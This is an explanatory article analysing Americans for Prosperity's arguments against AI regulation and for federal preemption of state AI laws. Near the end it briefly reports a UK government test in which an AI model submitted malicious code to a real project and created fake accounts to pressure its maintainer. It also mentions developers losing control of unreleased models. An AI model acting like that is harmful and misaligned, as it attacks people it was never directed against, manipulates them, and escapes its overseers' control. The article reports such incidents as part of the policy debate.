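# Americans for Prosperity on AI policy: its principles and its case for light regulation

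## What is Americans for Prosperity, and what did it say about technology before the AI debate?

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) is a libertarian-conservative US advocacy group. It lobbies, buys advertising and organises volunteers to support lower taxes, less public spending and lighter regulation, and it has taken positions on artificial intelligence since at least 2020. It argues, roughly, that developers should be free to build and release AI systems without government permission, that the law should deal with harms after they occur, and (more recently) that Congress rather than the states should write the rules. Before AI became a political subject, AFP had made similar arguments about broadband, online privacy and driverless cars.

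### The organisation and its people

AFP was formed in 2004, when internal rivalries split Citizens for a Sound Economy into AFP and FreedomWorks. David Koch of Koch Industries said in 2009 that he and his brother Charles had provided the initial funding, and AFP became the brothers' main political advocacy group. A Koch Industries spokesperson has said that the Koch companies do not direct it. Its other funding is only partly known because the law does not generally require nonprofits of its type to name their donors. Documented grants include $32.3 million in 2012 from Freedom Partners, a Koch-related funder, and $11 million between 2002 and 2010 from Donors Trust, a fund that passes on other people's donations. AFP's revenue in 2024 was about $224 million.

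It also has an unusually large presence in the states. In a 2017 press release, *FCC Vote to Repeal Net Neutrality Will Restore Internet Freedom*, the group claimed 36 state chapters, 3.2 million activists and more than 100,000 donors. Some chapters work on state technology bills. The Virginia chapter backed three in its state's legislature, according to a January 2020 notice (Americans for Prosperity, 2020).

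AFP Foundation is a separate legal body that shares offices and staff with AFP. It is a charity, so gifts to it are tax-deductible, and the law largely bars it from political activity. The Foundation does much of the legal work. When the Trump administration asked regulators in 2020 to reinterpret the law on online platforms, the Foundation filed the legal argument against the request, while AFP activists sent in more than 2,000 comments. Similarly, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, AFP issued a critical statement, and the Foundation filed a records request and then a lawsuit.

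A few people wrote the group's texts on technology and AI. Billy Easley II was its technology analyst in 2019 and 2020. James Czerniawski later took on that work and wrote most of the AI material of 2023 and 2024. Mario Ottero has also written on AI for the group. Brent Gardner, the chief government affairs officer, was the lead signatory of a January 2026 letter to Congress from Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies.

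### Permissionless innovation

AFP's technology policy is based on the idea of "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, who spent twelve years as a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, did the most to popularise the term, though the think tank IPI points out that he did not coin it. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) defines it as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default" and that society can address any problems later. The opposing view is the precautionary principle, under which the law restricts an invention until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It*, Thierer (2022) compares the two defaults to a green light and a red light.

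They differ on the burden of proof. Thierer calls his view "not an absolutist position" and does not rule out regulation in advance, but he wants anyone proposing such a rule to show by a strict comparison of costs and benefits why experiment must stop. His main reason is that the costs of a ban are hard to see. Until the early 1990s the US government prohibited commercial use of the internet, and nobody could count the businesses that failed to appear. After the government lifted the ban, online shops, search engines and social networks followed. This is a good example of an unseen cost but a weaker guide to safety rules, because a ban on commerce over a government research network was never meant to protect anyone from a dangerous product.

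Lawyers draw a related distinction between ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, and ex post rules, which punish or compensate harm afterwards. Take a program that ranks job applicants. Under an ex ante rule, the developer might have to submit it to a regulator, with tests showing how it scores men and women, and employers couldn't use it until the regulator approved it. Under an ex post rule, employers could start using it immediately. If it turned out to discriminate against women, rejected applicants could sue, and the prospect of paying damages would give the next developer a reason to test.

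The first approach delays every such program, including the harmless ones, and relies on the regulator knowing what to test for. The second imposes no burden until something goes wrong, but it works only if a victim can discover the harm, prove it and find a defendant able to pay. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that a program ranked her, let alone how it ranked everybody else. So the case for ex post rules depends a good deal on how visible the harm is, and also on whether money can make up for it.

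### Privacy, cars and broadband

AFP used Thierer's phrase as the title of its issue page *Permissionless Innovation* (2019), which consists of three sentences, one each on privacy, driverless cars and antitrust. AFP says there that privacy rules should not restrict competition or impede innovation, and that driverless cars need a federal framework with maximum flexibility and no technological mandates. It also says Congress should resist calls to "politicize and weaponize" antitrust enforcement. Press releases, letters and articles from the same period give more detail.

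On privacy, AFP wanted the law to act almost entirely after harm had occurred. Easley (2019), in *Protect Privacy Without Destroying Innovation*, wanted it to address practices that injure customers and leave data collection alone, arguing that limits on collection would not secure the data companies still hold. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress Must Protect Consumer Privacy Without Threatening Innovation* added that liability should depend on injury, that remedies should be proportionate, and that the framework should rely on enforcement over "prescriptive government design of business practices". AFP also opposed giving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, broad power to write privacy rules. How well this approach protects people depends on how injury is defined. Easley wanted Congress to define it before the FTC could take cases, and a narrow definition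 would leave many people whose data had leaked with no remedy.

The first of the five principles in that press release was that federal privacy law must override state law. In Americans for Prosperity's *It's Time for Federal Privacy Legislation* (2019), Easley asked for a statute that "preempts state efforts to write de facto national legislation". The worry is that a company with customers everywhere may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide, and that state's legislature then governs people who never voted for it. AFP made the same complaint about state AI laws some years later.

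AFP again wanted national rules for driverless cars. Americans for Prosperity's *Lawmakers Should Green-Light Self-Driving Car Bills* (2018) backed the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, citing 40,000 road deaths a year and an estimate that human error plays a part in about 94 percent of crashes. It welcomed the prospect of the first clear nationwide standards for such vehicles. R Street Institute's *Feedback on federal automated vehicle legislation*, a joint letter that Easley signed for AFP, called for Washington to set uniform standards for design, safety and performance, exempt more test vehicles from existing standards, and leave the states' liability law in place. So AFP could accept ex ante safety standards, which bind before a crash, at least where the alternative was a different standard in each state. The letter also opposed a ban on clauses that commit customers to arbitration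 before any dispute arises, calling arbitration a clear and cheap way to settle claims. But arbitration also keeps claims out of open court, so defending it is hard to square with light regulation if lawsuits are supposed to take the place of rules.

Antitrust law mostly acts after the fact, and AFP wanted to keep the existing law and enforce it. AFP's *Misguided Senate Tech Legislation Harms Consumers, Gives Washington Bureaucrats More Power* opposed a bill aimed at the largest technology firms, while noting that AFP had asked for more money for the FTC and other antitrust enforcers. AFP took the same approach to net neutrality. In 2017 it campaigned to repeal the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic or charging for priority. AFP's *Keep the Internet Open to Investment and Innovation* (2019) praised a "light touch approach" and said the FTC would still act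 against providers that behaved unfairly. It also blamed the rules for a fall of more than 5.6 percent in broadband investment, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the fall.

### Online speech, and a first position on AI

AFP's position on online speech is relevant to AI because it concerns who should be liable for harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. AFP defended it against Republicans as well as Democrats. It opposed a 2019 bill from Senator Josh Hawley and then President Trump's May 2020 executive order, which told regulators to write new rules on how the law applies. In Americans for Prosperity's *White House Executive Order a Counterproductive Step to Addressing Social Media Bias* (2020), Easley said that people, "not the tools they use", are responsible for what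 they do online. In a question-and-answer piece for Americans for Prosperity (2020), he called government "historically, the greater threat to free speech". This was a principled stand for a group on the right in 2020. But because Section 230 limits liability after harm has occurred, AFP was asking for limits on whom injured people could sue as well as for less regulation in advance.

Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Endorses Bipartisan Efforts to Maintain America's Leadership in Tech* (September 2020), an early statement on AI itself, supported two bills, the AI in Government Act and the American COMPETE Act. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the first would set up a federal body to advise agencies on AI, help them adopt it and publish information about the government's AI projects. The second covered AI and other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing and blockchain,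 and passed the House the day AFP endorsed it. Easley praised the bills for an "evidence-based, ethical and effective approach" to the government's own use of AI, and warned against losing the lead to other countries. The endorsement is consistent with permissionless innovation because its ethical demands apply to government agencies, not private developers.

### AI in elections, 2024

The free-speech position carried over to AI almost unchanged when Congress took up election deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of candidates. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee considered three bills:

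| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| S. 2770, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates; let candidates seek takedown orders and damages |
| S. 3875, AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require a disclaimer on political ads "substantially generated" by AI |
| S. 3897, Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices |

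Campaign Legal Center (2024) argued for all three bills in a letter from its founder Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Potter argued that AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections, and that nobody has a right to deliberately defraud voters. He also cited a University of Maryland survey that found 84 percent of registered voters wanted to prohibit deepfakes in political ads and 83 percent wanted them labelled. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the bills' lead sponsor, told the Senate that S. 2770 exempted parody, satire and news reporting, and that 18 states had already passed laws on the issue, according to the Congressional Record (2024).

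In *Testimony* for AFP, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024) called the bills "a classic case of a solution in search of a problem". They feared that "materially deceptive" could cover software that removes a candidate's wrinkles, or a flag added behind a portrait. They objected to judging deception by what a reasonable person would think, since partisans disagree about that. They also warned that candidates would use the new right to sue to tie up rivals in court and to threaten bloggers, who lacked the protection the bill gave established media. They said S. 3875 could make disclaimers take up as much of a ten-second ad as its message. Even the voluntary guidelines worried them, because they thought the Biden administration tended to turn voluntary commitments into demands.

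The photo-editing objection does not fit S. 3875 well, because Potter's letter, written two days before the testimony, already described the bill as excluding minor changes such as resizing and colour editing. The objection to lawsuits is stronger, since a court order that takes down an ad in the last week of a campaign does damage even if the ad later turns out to be lawful. But it is a slightly awkward argument for AFP. S. 2770 set up no approval process and let the injured party sue over a fake that somebody had already distributed, which is more or less the after-the-fact remedy that AFP recommends elsewhere. AFP's argument here relied much more on free speech than on permissionless innovation.

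AFP also said that the bills intruded on an area that the states largely handle. Bailey and Korst, of AFP's staff, went further in a blog post the day before the testimony, *No, we don't need a new federal law to address AI*, writing that businesses and "more nimble state governments" were better suited than Washington to address AI. That is hard to reconcile with what AFP had said about privacy in 2019, or would say about AI by 2026. The committee approved all three bills. On July 31 Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the first two by unanimous consent, but Senator Deb Fischer blocked both, calling S. 2770 overly broad.

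The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had proposed its own rule on a 3–2 party-line vote. According to the law firm Pillsbury, radio and television stations would have to ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content, announce it on air if so, and keep a record. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the FEC's power over campaign disclaimers did not prevent the FCC from acting, and that the rule would reduce confusion among voters.

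The comment that Americans for Prosperity (2024) filed against the rule is more careful than the Senate testimony. Its best point is that the FCC's definition was too broad. The proposal covered any image, audio or video made with "computational technology" that depicts a person or event, which would include Photoshop and nearly every modern ad. If nearly every ad carried a label, viewers would learn nothing from it. FIRE, a free-speech group, opposed the rule on similar grounds. Even the privacy group EPIC (2024), which supported the rule, complained that a general announcement would not distinguish an AI-written jingle from a deepfake of an opponent. EPIC wanted to fix this by requiring more detailed disclosure, whereas AFP wanted the FCC to drop the rule.

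AFP argued that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a question of great political importance, and that the FCC was relying on a general rulemaking clause from 1937. It praised the FEC for deciding that existing law was enough, and said the FEC had "both the expertise and wisdom" to judge. Four months earlier, AFP's witnesses had told the Senate that the FEC knew election law but not technology. These views are compatible, but AFP seems to have rated the FEC more highly after it declined to regulate.

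AFP also had a direct interest in the outcome. The rule covered issue ads, and in the 2014 midterm elections AFP spent more on political television advertising than any other group that wasn't a political action committee.

AFP's main evidence that existing law suffices was the response to a January 2024 robocall, in which a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced the call within three weeks, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine on the consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, and the state charged him with 13 felonies and 13 misdemeanours. AFP added that researchers had found AI interference in only 19 of more than 100 national elections since 2023, with no clear sign that it had changed a result. Those figures are reasonable grounds for calm about 2024, but less so about later years with better fakes. The robocall is also weaker evidence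 than AFP suggested, because the calls reached voters before anyone could act, the FCC's fine relied on a caller ID law that would not cover a television ad, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state charges in June 2025.

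## Which AI rules does AFP oppose, and how does it answer the safety case for them?

AFP objected to the election bills mainly on free-speech grounds. It has also fought rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Supporters defend those rules mainly on safety grounds. Between 2023 and 2025, AFP or AFP Foundation opposed a federal licence to build AI, President Biden's executive order, a Commerce Department reporting rule and a California bill known as SB 1047. Of these, only the licence would have made developers wait for government approval.

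### Licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those that could pose significant risks (Fortune, 2025). AFP responded the same week in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, arguing that a license would work as a "regulatory moat" around OpenAI because a company with billions behind it can bear compliance costs far more easily than a newcomer can. In AFP's view, exempting small firms would not help much, since a start-up would then have a reason to stay small.

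AFP also called licensing a backhanded way to license speech. A government that can refuse a licence can pressure whoever needs one, and AFP asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get approval for its chatbot. AFP also denied that AI was a lawless "wild west", pointing out that four federal agencies had promised in April 2023 to enforce existing law against AI companies.

The moat argument is a reasonable concern about competition, but it doesn't address whether the danger is real, since Altman could be both self-interested and right. The point about existing law is weaker, because the four agencies' statement was about discrimination and bias in automated systems, while Altman wanted a licence for models with dangerous capabilities.

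Events in 2026 gave AFP's worry about political pressure some support. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance. Less than two weeks later Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said that the administration's first priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", a leading AI developer. AFP had imagined a conservative start-up as the victim, but the worry about official discretion is the same. But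 no federal licence existed at the time, so officials evidently don't need one to single out a company.

### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition printed in the Federal Register (2024), this is a large model trained on broad data that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report:

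- training that they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

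AFP responded the same day with *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), in which James Czerniawski said the order would expand government oversight and copy Europe's "abysmal tech policy strategy". He approved of the order's aim of admitting more skilled immigrants but did not discuss its reporting duties.

AFP raised a more specific objection two weeks later, about the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War-era law behind the duties. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), Thomas Kimbrell of AFP Foundation said that Congress should enact any regulation of AI, and that treating AI as an emergency gave Congress's economic powers to the president. AFP added that the duties seemed to cover developers without government contracts. A newsletter from Americans for Prosperity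 (2024) described the DPA as a law for reordering contracts and supply chains in a war or emergency.

That description leaves out the part of the DPA that Commerce used. One section lets the president obtain information from "any person", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and Commerce regularly surveys industry under it. The wording Commerce quoted doesn't require a war or a government contract, so AFP overstated its case when it called this an abuse of emergency powers. It is still fair to ask whether Congress meant a survey power to support permanent reporting on the safety of commercial products. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any court ruled on it.

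### The records suit

AFP Foundation used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to look for the administration's legal reasoning. In November 2023 it asked the Commerce Department for records showing what authority it had to impose the reporting duties. It also asked the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology how the new US AI Safety Institute had come about, who funded it and under what law. Both requests covered senior officials' emails, with search terms that included "Defense Production Act", "Obama" and "Center for Humane Technology", an advocacy group.

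Both agencies missed their December deadlines, and the Foundation sued on January 10, 2024. In the complaint, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked a federal court in Washington only to make the two agencies process the requests and hand over the records. The suit did not challenge the order itself, although the title of the announcement, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), suggests that it did. A win would have left the reporting duties in place.

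How the suit ended is unclear. Americans for Prosperity (2025) attacked the order again in a March 2025 filing on the Trump administration's planned AI policy, but cited no records from the case.

### The Commerce reporting rule

Commerce had sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, on the day AFP announced the suit. In September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly notices to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule would cover anyone who conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned one within six months, and anyone acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster, at its theoretical maximum speed, would take about twelve days to reach the training threshold. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposed rule would not let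 BIS stop a training run or a release.

AFP Foundation asked the department to withdraw the proposal. In an October press release, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) argued that the proposal lacked clear legal authority, would deter innovation with red tape, would put proprietary information at risk and would impose a duty with no end date.

The complaint about red tape is hard to sustain. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even if BIS underestimated the hours tenfold, a company that can afford a training run of this size can afford the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the business lobby, also worried about the burden, but it asked for annual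 instead of quarterly reports. The moat argument against licensing doesn't apply here either, because the rule would have covered the incumbents and spared nearly everyone else.

The Foundation had a better case on confidentiality. A file describing how every frontier developer protects its models would be a valuable target for theft by a foreign intelligence service, and BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Lawful disclosure was a small risk, because the DPA forbids publication of such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

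The Foundation was also partly right that the reporting duty was open-ended. A company could stop filing after seven consecutive quarters with nothing to report, but an active developer would never qualify. BIS could also ask about subjects beyond those listed.

Most of these problems were fixable. The Center for AI Policy, a group that favours safety rules, proposed an encrypted platform for the files in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It also urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly, which would have answered the objection about legal authority. But the Foundation wanted the rule gone, and by March 2025 AFP was asking for a moratorium on new AI rules.

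### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In two sentences of its March 2025 filing, AFP calls the bill "extraordinarily bad", says it would have created "a massive bureaucracy", and credits Newsom with recognising that the approach was deeply flawed.

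Newsom rejected the bill's approach, but for different reasons than AFP. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject. AFP shares his interest in how people use models, but not his willingness to act before a catastrophe.

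### What AFP wants instead

The March 2025 filing also has AFP's fullest list of alternatives. In it, AFP argues that existing law already covers many uses of AI. Where Congress does legislate, AFP wants enforcement after the fact, aimed at particular uses and harms, and wants open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) treated the same as closed ones. It cites a study that valued open-source software at over $8 trillion, and warns that restrictions on open models would invite a First Amendment challenge.

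AFP also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised exemptions that let a company try a product without meeting every rule. Its model is a programme at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance. AFP backs Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act, which would set up an Office of Federal Regulatory Relief inside the White House office that reviews regulations. It also wants every agency to have a version of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that helped produce several Covid vaccines in nine months.

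These ideas could well speed up useful products, especially in medicine and finance, where there are many rules to grant exemptions from. They do very little about frontier models, which were subject to hardly any federal rules. Warp Speed is also an odd precedent for a critic of rules that apply before a product's release, since the vaccines still went through clinical trials and regulators reviewed the results before anyone outside a trial got a dose.

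Much of the filing is about electricity. Data centres used roughly 2 percent of US power, and AFP cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that their demand would grow by 160 percent by 2030. AFP wants faster permits and more supply. It also suggests leasing federal land for data centres, though it concedes that water is scarce in parts of the West.

AFP blames slow permitting and the precautionary principle for the state of nuclear power. By its count, the United States has licensed and completed only one new reactor in the nearly half-century since it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AFP makes this argument about energy, but it applies to AI licensing more directly than most of what the group wrote in 2023. Although nuclear power carries a real risk of catastrophe, licensing it still did substantial harm because utilities burned coal and gas instead of building more reactors.

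### From real risks to science fiction

AFP has written about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm through misuse of AI or loss of human control, mainly in its newsletters. The first and most measured, *What does the rise of Artificial Intelligence mean*, appeared in August 2023. In it, Czerniawski granted that such a powerful technology brings risks, called for a serious conversation about jobs, and named deepfakes and privacy as further concerns. He described people in "doomsday prediction hats" who liken AI to pandemics and nuclear war as "an extreme outlier". He referred readers to *AI Will Save the World*, an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, and warned again against a licensing regime.

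The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war seems to refer to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published that May. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. "Outlier" is a poor description of these people, though they may all have been wrong.

The tone had changed by November, when Americans for Prosperity's *News round-up* opened with a 1983 decree by Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, that made citizens get police permission to own a typewriter. It presented Biden's order as the latest in a series of panics over things like telegraphs, novels and bicycles, drawing on the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents unfounded fears of technology. It also repeated a White House aide's remark that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching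 a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. AFP still acknowledged "genuine concerns" about how people could use AI.

The typewriter story fits an argument about censorship. Ceaușescu wanted to know who was writing against him, and nobody thought typewriters might cause mass deaths. A collection of unfounded fears can't show how often fears of new technology are unfounded, because it leaves out the ones that came true. As for the film, what first worried Biden has no bearing on whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, which people can test.

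Czerniawski went further in the 2024 Americans for Prosperity newsletter, urging the country not to give in to "the doomer vision". He quoted Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future, a group opposed to AI regulation, who objected to controls imposed because "a few billionaires are kept up at night by science fiction". Czerniawski began with everyday uses of AI, such as school apps, digital assistants and fitness watches. None of these came near the order's reporting threshold. Later that year, BIS estimated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below it.

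AFP makes two kinds of argument. Its objections about legal authority, cost and confidentiality would apply even if the danger were real, and some of them are good, but in that case they would justify a better-drafted law. AFP's case for having no such rule at all depends on its other argument, that the danger is mostly imaginary. It supports that claim with analogy and ridicule, and the newsletters don't discuss any test of what a model can do.

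### Warning before harm

Supporters of the reporting rule were mostly concerned with future models, and wanted the government to learn of a dangerous capability before anyone used it. The Center for AI Policy wanted BIS to be able to see whether companies tested their models before release. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, thought quarterly reports were too slow. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, he asked for notice of unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovery. He also wanted raw test data because companies usually report averages, which can hide a rare result, and even a rare result matters when one biological attack could be a catastrophe.

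AFP prefers that the law act after harm occurs, but damages can't undo deaths, and the harm may exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion trains a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a court can't take more than the developer has, so the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. Its shareholders would therefore expect to lose money on a $50 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the public would benefit by far more than that.

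AFP's preference for enforcement aimed at how AI is used widens this gap. If a terrorist uses an open model to make a pathogen, enforcement would target the terrorist, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter him. The law could also make the developer liable, and the Center for AI Policy suggested clearer liability as one way to change companies' incentives. AFP doesn't address that option in its March 2025 filing.

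AFP could reply that reporting alone prevents nothing. The Center for AI Policy conceded that reports don't guarantee responsible behaviour. Someone in government has to understand them and have the power to act, and the Commerce rule gave BIS no such power. The rule can therefore be seen as a modest first step or as the start of a much larger system of control. AFP seems to take the second view, which has some basis because some supporters did want mandatory safety measures to follow.

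Evidence from 2026 on the safety case is mixed. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted.

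The trial is good evidence against one fear, but it used models that are now well over a year old. The UK test ran with cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Still, in that test an AI system attacked a real target that nobody had told it to attack, which is close to what AFP's newsletters had dismissed as a film plot.

Safety groups took that summer's incidents as proof of their case. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups claim that the incidents make catastrophic risk "clear", but the incidents can't establish that, since none was a catastrophe. The complaint about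 disclosure is better founded, because outsiders can't judge incidents they never hear about. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House instead announced an accord with the industry later that month, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

AFP does not appear to have responded to the incidents. Brent Gardner signed a coalition letter on AI for the group in March 2026, before the incidents happened (Gardner, Chilson and colleagues, 2026). The closest thing to a sign that AFP might compromise is an October 2025 letter in which Ottero (2025) asked the White House for a federal framework that "ensures accountability through transparency". If AFP would accept a federal law requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety tests, its position would be fairly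 close to what the Center for AI Policy requested in 2024.

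## Why does AFP want Congress, and not the states, to make AI rules?

AFP wants Congress to write the rules for AI and the states to hold off in the meantime. The October 2025 letter in which Ottero asked for transparency was mainly about which government should write those rules. AFP argues that because AI products cross state lines, fifty sets of rules cost more than one, small companies can least afford the difference, and a large state like California may end up deciding for everybody. This argument has barely changed since early 2025, but AFP's request has changed more, from a general pause on new AI rules to preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state ones.

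### From a learning period to preemption

Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025), filed in March, asked the White House to push for a moratorium, a period in which governments may not make or enforce new AI rules. AFP called this a "learning period" for Congress and federal regulators, who it said should understand the technology before regulating it. The filing did not specify how long the moratorium would last or make clear whether it would bind federal agencies as well as states. AFP also wanted Congress to write the administration's approach into law, since a later president could easily undo executive actions.

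That spring, a draft of President Trump's budget bill included a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that more than 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing it. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. AFP had asked for a moratorium before the provision appeared, but that doesn't show that AFP influenced it.

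Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan. Brent Gardner welcomed the plan in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) and urged Congress to "codify these efforts", without mentioning state laws. Ottero took up state regulation again in October. In AFP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asked the White House science office for a temporary moratorium on new AI regulations until a consistent national framework existed. That moratorium could last indefinitely, because Congress might never agree on a framework.

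In December Trump signed an executive order challenging state AI laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. The following month AFP led a coalition of 43 organisations that asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) praises Trump's leadership on AI but doesn't mention his order, name the state laws to be preempted, or say how long preemption should last. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* confirms that AFP "spearheaded" the effort.

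In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Gardner was the first signatory of a coalition letter, published by Independent Women (2026), that urged Congress to adopt the framework. The framework sets no end date for preemption, so within two months AFP had gone from backing a temporary measure to backing one that could be permanent.

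The framework does include some new federal rules. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. AFP usually resists duties like this one, which apply before any harm has occurred. For frontier models, the framework would put no safety duties on developers and calls only for national security agencies to be able to understand what the models can do and plan for any concerns.

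### Does the argument work?

A company trains a model once and people in every state use it, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country. This is a good reason for Congress to deal with training, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from regulating how its own landlords, employers or police use AI. The White House framework partly makes this distinction. It would bar states from regulating AI development but leave them in charge of their own use of AI and of where companies may build data centres. AFP's 2025 filings do not distinguish between training and use.

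AFP cites the number of AI bills as evidence that differing laws are a burden. It reported over 700 in Congress and the states in 2024, then more than 800 in the states alone by mid-March 2025, or about 11 a day. By October its count was over 1,000. No one has to comply with a bill unless it passes, however, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of AFP's October figure.

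The number of state laws is a poor guide to their cost, because a company can cheaply obey several laws that require the same thing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a legal analysis that favours federal safety rules, describes the transparency requirements for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. AFP has argued that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers through higher prices, but its letters don't estimate those costs.

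Colorado is a better example for AFP. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and AFP quotes Governor Jared Polis, who warned when he signed it of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". According to Bullock, Colorado has since replaced the law with less onerous requirements. So Polis was probably right about the law, but the state corrected its mistake without Congress.

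AFP's argument about small companies depends on whom a law covers. It fits California's AB 2013 well, because that law makes model developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, which a start-up with one lawyer will find harder than Google will. But California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument doesn't fit that law.

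The January coalition also included NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies. If differing state laws mainly protected those companies from competition by start-ups, they would have less reason to want the laws removed. More likely, the laws burden companies of every size, and the largest have the most to gain from avoiding rules written specifically for them.

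AFP's point about California is in some tension with its point about cost. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face one standard in practice, and the complaint is that the wrong people chose it. If they face many conflicting standards, California hasn't set the national rule. Some laws can have the first effect and others the second, but AFP doesn't say which.

AFP had already objected to who chose the standard in privacy law, and a federal AI law would resolve that objection. A moratorium on state AI rules without a federal law would remove the rule Californians had chosen and give people elsewhere no new protection.

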